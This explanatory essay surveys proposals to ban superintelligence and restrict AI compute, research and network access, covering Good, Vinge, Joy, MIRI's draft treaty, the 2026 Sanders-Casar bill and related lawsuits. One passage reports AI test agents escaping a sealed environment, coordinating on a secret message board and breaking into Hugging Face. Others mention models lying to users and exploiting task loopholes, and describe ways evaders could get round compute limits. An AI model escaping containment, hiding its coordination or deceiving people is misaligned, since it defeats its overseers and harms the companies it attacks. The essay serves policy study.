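# Proposals to restrict AI research and the internet to prevent a singularity, and the charge that they are a pretext

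## The singularity and the idea of preventing it by law

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve their own intelligence until humans can no longer follow or control it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades before legislators did. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) quotes a 1951 speech in which the British mathematician Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control.

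Since 2023 some researchers, campaigners and company heads have asked governments to prevent or at least delay a singularity. They have proposed bans on superintelligence (an AI system substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks), limits on computing power and research, and controls on what AI systems can access through the internet. Some opponents reply that the danger is unproven or that the measures would not work. Others say the danger is a pretext for shielding the leading companies from competitors, enlarging the powers of the state or winning publicity. These two kinds of objection require different evidence, but people who argue about AI law often switch between them.

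### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the reasoning behind the fear. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage.

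A few years later, Good (1965) condensed this into a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought that someone would more likely than not build one before 2000.

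Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Advocates of restriction trace their fear to this paper, although Good was arguing for speed.

Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the process Good described, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build better ones still. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Partial forms, in which engineers use AI tools to write the code for the next model, vary in degree, so lawmakers would have to specify the degree at which a law against recursive self-improvement applies.

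There is a gap in the argument, between "could design better machines" and "explosion". A machine might improve its successor a little, the successor might manage a smaller improvement, and the series might peter out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accordingly treats Good's claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one about returns: how much further intelligence a system gains when it reinvests its intelligence in its own design. A toy equation shows what is at stake. Let I stand for the design ability of AI systems, and suppose that it grows at the rate

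dI/dt = k · I^a

where k is a constant and a measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If a equals 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If a is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Real machines would run into limits of energy, hardware and time for experiments well before that. Still, the difference between a slow climb and a runaway depends on a quantity for which Good gave no value, and Yudkowsky presented the matter as an open problem.

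Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, called this runaway the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

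Vinge saw several routes to the singularity besides a computer that wakes up. Biologists might improve the human brain, interfaces might link people and computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, and large networks might "wake up" together with their users. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of the projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and that it might bring on the singularity first. The network was therefore part of the discussion early on, but Vinge worried about what it might become, while people who want network controls today worry mostly about what an AI system could do through it.

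Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, he noted, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap. But he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

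He also doubted that gentler safeguards would work. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, he argued, would within years of its own time come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. Engineers could build rules of conduct into the machine, but he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer a version without them.

Vinge's argument rests mostly on competition. It is persuasive about a country or company that stops alone, but much weaker against an agreement whose parties can check on one another, because he did not examine one. The prohibition he cited came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

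### Relinquishment and its enforcement

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had spent much of his career on computer networking. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), his essay for the magazine *Wired*, looked at real agreements and warned of three technologies: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, enough to make robots of human intelligence possible. He singled out the three technologies because they could replicate themselves, so that one robot or engineered organism could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials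 and large plants.

He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, and that escaping into space would abandon most of humanity.

Joy cited three precedents: the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He also described the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the United Nations received in 1946 but never adopted. The Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb three years later.

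Joy argued that nuclear weapons had been easier to monitor, because atomic tests leave measurable radioactivity and governments in 1945 could separate military from commercial work reasonably well. Companies would pursue the new technologies everywhere for profit, so checking that they had really given one up would require inspection of the kind used for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", both online and at physical sites. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action, but hoped that new protections for intellectual property, an oath for scientists and brave whistleblowers would make the system bearable.

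The best-known reply came from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. They differed over what Kurzweil called the "granularity" of relinquishment. He argued that nobody could abandon a whole field like nanotechnology, because it resulted from a trend toward miniaturization in all of technology rather than from a single project. He warned that countries that tried would ruin their economies and forgo cures for disease, and that research would continue underground, where only the least responsible practitioners would do it. He favored "fine-grained" limits instead, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which engineers would forgo devices that can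 copy themselves in a natural environment.

Kurzweil made the argument about tyranny three years later, when he testified before the US House Committee on Science in April 2003. In his written statement, included in the committee's hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he wrote that relinquishing nanotechnology would mean relinquishing essentially all technology, which "would require a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". He was writing only about nanotechnology there, but in The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* he applied the same point to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together.

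The strength of this argument depends on how widely the forbidden activity is spread. An enforcer has to watch almost everyone if a field advances on hundreds of fronts with ordinary equipment, but only a few sites if it needs enormous installations. Kurzweil's own program also included some surveillance. It called for regulatory oversight and "computer-assisted surveillance" by the police, and he acknowledged the conflict with privacy, citing the dispute over Carnivore, an FBI system for intercepting e-mail. Both men expected some monitoring but disagreed about how much there should be and who should be monitored.

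Kurzweil also cited computer viruses as evidence. They replicate themselves, yet an industry without regulation or licensed practitioners had kept them to a nuisance. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified at the same hearing, objected that viruses stay inside computer systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the biosphere. He preferred technologies with reversible effects and wanted small-scale trials first. A similar disagreement is also part of the present dispute, where one side wants to repair faults as they appear and the other fears a fault that nobody can repair.

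### From a duty to study to the summer of 2026

The first American legislation to mention superhuman AI came out of the same debate. Committee staff cited Joy's essay in the briefing paper for the 2003 hearing, but noted that many experts considered his predictions science fiction. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then sponsored an amendment on "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. The resulting law of December 2003, as set out in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), requires the federal nanotechnology program to ensure that researchers consider ethical and societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

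The law required officials to study the matter but did not require anyone to stop work. In the same statute, Congress called for American leadership in nanotechnology and authorized $385 million for the National Science Foundation's share of the work in fiscal 2005 alone. Sherman continued to pursue the subject through modest measures. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), dated June 2026, proposed a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own.

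In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, made a much bolder request in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The request was narrower than Joy's because it did not cover smaller models or most AI research. The leading laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

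A real incident became part of the discussion in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. CBS News reported that they had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and had coordinated through a secret message board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the attack.

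OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack and published their reports on 26 August, according to Fortune (August 2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents broke into a company but did not design better versions of themselves, and specialists disagree about how much the episode reveals about the larger danger. Still, it made the internet more prominent in the argument. CBS News also reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned that a "swarm" of AI could soon take control of the internet.

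People who want to prevent the singularity by law try to restrict computing power, research or access to networks, and many try to restrict more than one. Kurzweil's objection about enforcement is stronger against some of these restrictions than others.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI research to measure. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes many specialized chips. A government can track those chips or set a FLOP threshold, a legal limit based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that advanced chips are in limited supply and that their distribution and export are restricted. As long as that remains true, an enforcer has relatively few places to watch. Better training methods would make enforcement harder because developers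 could reach the same capability with less hardware.

Joy wanted to limit research, which is the hardest thing to restrict by law. A law might forbid a specific line of work, such as fully automated AI development, but people can still share a method as a file or carry it in their heads. Joy conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, do not have to be mined and that anyone can copy them freely.

Network access covers the computers, accounts and services that an AI system may reach, and the means of cutting it off. Restricting an AI system's use of the internet differs from restricting people's use of it, but the two can overlap in practice. A service that has to keep AI agents out needs a way to tell them from people, and may end up asking people to identify themselves.

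### Unjustified, profitable or pretextual

Suppose a government considers requiring every developer to get a license before training a model that uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A critic might make any of three claims about this rule.

The critic might say that the rule is unjustified because the danger is too small or too speculative, the license would not reduce it, or too many medicines and too much freedom would be lost. The critic can prove this without knowing who drafted the rule. Vinge's doubt and Kurzweil's reply to Joy were both objections of this kind. Kurzweil predicted that broad relinquishment would need a totalitarian state, but he did not say that Joy wanted one.

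A different complaint is that the rule benefits someone. A company with a large legal department can absorb the cost of a license more easily than a start-up can, and an agency that issues licenses gains staff and influence. To establish this, a critic has to show who bears the costs and who gains. But almost every rule benefits somebody, including rules that nearly everyone supports, such as fire codes, which bring business to sprinkler makers.

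The charge of pretext is that the stated reason for a measure is not the real one. Those who make it say that a company wants licensing because it will hold back competitors, or that officials want it because it will give them power, and that the talk of catastrophe is for show. Evidence for the charge has to concern what the advocates believed, what they said in private, and what they did when their declared aim conflicted with their interest. Pretext in the strict sense roughly requires that the advocates would still want the rule if they thought the danger imaginary, but would not want it if it brought them no advantage.

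In many real cases, motives will be mixed. A chief executive may sincerely fear superintelligence and also notice that a license would suit the company. People also readily believe what it benefits them to believe. An executive who has done so is biased, but the stated reason is still the real one. A campaigner, a senator and a company in the same coalition may all back a bill for different reasons, so anyone alleging a pretext has to say whose stated reason is false.

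Proving that the license rule was proposed as a pretext would not show whether it would lower the chance of a disaster or whether its drawbacks would be acceptable. Joy's essay gives an extreme example of judging an argument separately from the person who made it. The passage about intelligent machines that troubled him most, which he had found in a book by Kurzweil, turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that calling him a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". Kurzweil, who argued the other side, also quoted Kaczynski and agreed with him that the good and bad parts of technology are entangled, but rejected his conclusion.

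Motive is still worth investigating, because the public cannot check everything for itself. When a company reports that an unreleased model is dangerous, outsiders depend partly on its word, so a financial interest is a good reason to ask for independent tests. It is also a reason to read a bill closely, since a self-interested sponsor can use an exemption, a threshold or a definition to its advantage without changing the bill's stated purpose. The same caution applies to companies that would profit from having no rule.

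## The case for banning superintelligence and the research behind it

Vinge thought laws against superhuman machines would fail because a country that obeyed them would lose its lead to one that did not. Today's advocates of a ban agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. They conclude that all countries must stop together, and some have drafted rules for doing so.

### Why advocates want a ban

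In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. They argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Their argument leaves open that somebody might later learn to build one safely.

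A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would recognize a forbidden project.

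In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out the reasoning for a halt and a draft treaty. The reasoning starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A modern model's behavior comes from an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can edit them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Developers have failed to stop current models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users, or to prevent "jailbreaks", inputs that get around a model's restrictions. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers would succeed with a system that could keep them from correcting a mistake.

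The failures of current models are well documented, but they show only that training is unreliable. To conclude that AI would cause human extinction, one must also believe that a far more capable system would pursue aims of its own and that people would not survive the result. Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI might kill humans to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They think it is enough for their case that success at alignment is far from guaranteed, and do not try to prove that the problem will remain unsolved.

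Their case for a ban therefore does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and they consider that risk unacceptable. With a world population of about eight billion, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. Governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

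The comparison makes the 10% look more certain than it is. Nuclear engineers can use records of equipment failures, while the figure for AI is based on opinions. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other respondents presumably gave lower figures or none. Still, the risk would have to be very small to undermine the argument, since even a 0.1% chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths. The exact percentage matters less than whether a ban would lower it and what people would give up in return.

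Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Companies face the same problem. According to the findings in Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they would favor slowing or pausing if others did too. Executives who say this can sincerely want a halt and still keep building while their competitors do.

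The MIRI authors also consider a ban urgent. Some of the forecasts they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research. After that, they argue, AI systems might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years, much as Good had imagined. They want to stop development before any system can do this work, so their ban covers a lot of training and research that falls well short of superintelligence. Licensing would not satisfy them, because a regulator cannot certify a superintelligence as safe if nobody knows how to make one safe.

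Scher and colleagues openly seek allies who do not share their main fear. They point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and international instability, and that people might support it for those reasons alone.

### The draft agreement

The draft would have the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. As many countries as possible would join the agreement, but few would have a say in changing the rules, so that the council could react quickly to new technology. The two governments would not have to trust each other or the inspectors, because each could also check compliance through its own intelligence gathering.

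Under the proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a limit called the Strict Threshold. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using today's models.

Some models that companies have already released took more operations to train than the Strict Threshold allows. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Repeating either training run would be illegal under the proposal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high a much worse mistake than one that is too low. The council could revise the limit.

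To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing ones through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the small number of factories that make them. Owners would move large collections of chips to monitored sites. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips there were running an existing model or training a new one, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the job. Nobody could keep a cluster outside these sites with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

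The limit on chips and the limits on training fit together, as a short calculation shows. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach 10^22 operations, and so break the monitoring rule, in about 18 days. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would take the same cluster about five years. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete it in about seven hours.

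Evaders could shorten the five years. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which would cut the time to two and a half years. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could finish in 18 days if their owners could link them without losing efficiency. The chip limit is therefore safe only as long as training across scattered sites is inefficient. It would also weaken as algorithms and data improved.

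Countries that refused to join would face export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The coalition could add sanctions and visa bans, and if these failed, it would disrupt the forbidden project. Disrupting the project could lead to open conflict with a state that believed it was doing nothing wrong.

Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement, people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, so they also describe a series of smaller steps toward it. Many critics doubt that China would take part.

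### Forbidden research and how inspectors would look for it

The draft agreement also restricts research, because researchers would otherwise keep finding ways to get more out of the permitted computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance.

Scher leaves the exact boundary of the forbidden research to others but says it would probably include work on frontier models and general-purpose capabilities, methods that would help people evade inspection, such as decentralized training, and possibly the design of better AI chips. Under the draft agreement, some related research could continue under supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic could still offer access to their existing models but could not try to develop more capable ones.

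Much of this work needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s could do that much in under four days, and the draft agreement would let anyone own twice as many without inspection. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all such clusters in the world. The chip limit would therefore seriously hinder large training runs but barely affect small experiments.

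However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and finding out which ones still work requires more chips, which makes a researcher easier to detect. The relevant skills are also rare. Scher suggests tens of thousands of people as a reasonable estimate, although a count could range from a few thousand, for the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions if it included every software engineer.

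Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian enforcement is much weaker if inspectors watch 20,000 specialists instead of every programmer. Scher and colleagues promise narrow restrictions, but that promise is hard to assess before anyone has defined what they would cover.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, some of which are not ready for use. He gives the highest priority against secret projects to whistleblowers. Governments could offer asylum to their families and reward them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards informants, who receive 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects. Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals and suspicious hiring, and inspectors could interview researchers and search premises under international warrants. He also lists sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

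Companies with the relevant expertise would have to declare themselves and accept closer supervision. An AI system could screen their code and experiment logs for signs of forbidden work. Software could record what researchers did on their work devices, and employees from different divisions could periodically sign statements that nobody was breaking the rules. Auditors could work on site full-time, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other proposed mechanisms would let inspectors review the work running on declared chips, or would prevent the spread of AI systems capable of research.

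Some of Scher's precedents are less encouraging than others. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, but no member has ever used it. Inspectors of AI research would also often have to find the laboratories first, while nuclear inspectors already know where the power plants are.

Scher expects criminal penalties to discourage most people, and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of advances would take ten to a hundred years. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and a small model on a home computer is far harder to find than a scientist who has left a well-known company. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors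 would have to find the systems first. An agreement would be easiest to enforce while research still depends on a limited number of human specialists, and that may not be the case for long.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems. It also pointed to the three companies' earlier promises to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe.

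The sponsors introduced the full bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceed MIRI's Strict Threshold but would fall below the bill's limit for the pause.

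The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach the different limits, at the same speed and utilization as before.

| Total operations | Significance | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Enough for about half of the innovations in the study Scher cites | 2 days | 25 seconds |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the draft agreement | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | The draft agreement prohibits larger runs | 5 years | 7 hours |
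| 10^25 | The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill begins | 50 years | 3 days |

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The new agency would also monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

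People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

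The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to pausing before agreements are in place. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev as evidence that rivals can reach a deal. If the MIRI estimate is right and an American pause gains only about six months, diplomacy would have to succeed quickly, or export controls would have to hold other countries back in the meantime.

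*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. One, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not restrain it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

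### Whether the ban would cover existing systems

The first definition of superintelligence in the summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of fields or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

A prosecutor could apply this definition to products already in use without straining its wording much. A system that only equals people would qualify, and the sponsors did not specify which people. Current models can match an ordinary adult at translating, summarizing documents, writing code and answering exam questions, which a court might well consider a broad range of tasks. They would probably fall outside the definition if the standard were the best human experts, or if the range had to include work such as running a laboratory for a year.

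OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, inadvertently supported the wider reading. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), Axios reports. Scher and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Such a system would easily meet the September 3 definition, so the proposed ban on superintelligence was also a ban on AGI, whether or not Astra qualified.

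The sponsors had tightened the wording by 23 September. Their press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Equaling people is no longer enough, and "most" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range", so existing systems are much more likely to fall outside this definition. It still doesn't specify which person an AI is compared with, though, and Stan describes the bill itself as covering most domains "or tasks". Those two words could matter in court, because a lawyer can divide office work into thousands of small tasks and count the ones that a model does better.

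The second definition covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is not generally superior to people. In the earlier summary, this included "undermining the U.S. government", which might have described a good tool for hacking or propaganda. The later press release mentions only overthrowing it. Nobody can safely test for such a capability directly, so the department would have to infer it from more modest experiments.

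Another clause might affect existing products more than either definition. Casar said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Stan, however, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests supervision and not necessarily prohibition. The difference is large because a flat ban on systems that can deceive people would cover much of what AI companies now sell. Current models already lie to their users, as Scher and colleagues point out.

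An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to a summary on the legislative website Congress Docket, the term covers AI that combines long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains and the potential to modify itself to get around human control, so doing well on tests would not be enough for a model to qualify.

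Precise wording is especially important when the penalty is prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A developer cannot measure all of a model's abilities until after training it, and might discover only then that building it was a crime. A FLOP threshold gives clear notice in advance but measures ability poorly. Sanders and Casar use a threshold for the pause and capability tests for the permanent ban, which leaves the harder judgment to the new department.

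### Data centers and the courts

Sanders had tried a different route six months earlier, when he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He presented the proposal jointly with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

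The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that have very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 20-megawatt site could house about 14,000 of them. Laboratories could still train models at existing sites, so the moratorium would limit the growth of computing power without capping the amount used in a single training run.

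Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing further laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to stop new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, make them create union jobs, and let local communities reject them. Sanders quotes warnings of extinction in the bill's findings, but most of these conditions are unrelated to that risk, and the moratorium could continue even if researchers solved alignment. The bill is still a poor example of a hidden agenda, because Sanders wrote his other aims into it.

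The bill would also address foreign competition by requiring the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws. American chip companies would lose sales, and the policy would restrain other countries only as long as they could not make good enough chips or buy them elsewhere.

On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The four nonprofits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and are adding to the danger by handing AI research over to AI.

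The groups rely on California's law against unfair competition, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they claim the companies violate state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers. They also cite a California law that bars developers from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes executives' warnings about the end of civilization, which the plaintiffs treat as admissions. It also cites a filing Anthropic made with the Securities and Exchange Commission two days before the lawsuit, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

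Others had already asked courts for similar orders. In 2023 anonymous plaintiffs in a case mainly about personal data sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's commercial development, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They also wanted safeguards to keep the technology from surpassing human intelligence. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to users. They want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

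When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, the Alliance asked a judge to halt progress at five companies immediately.

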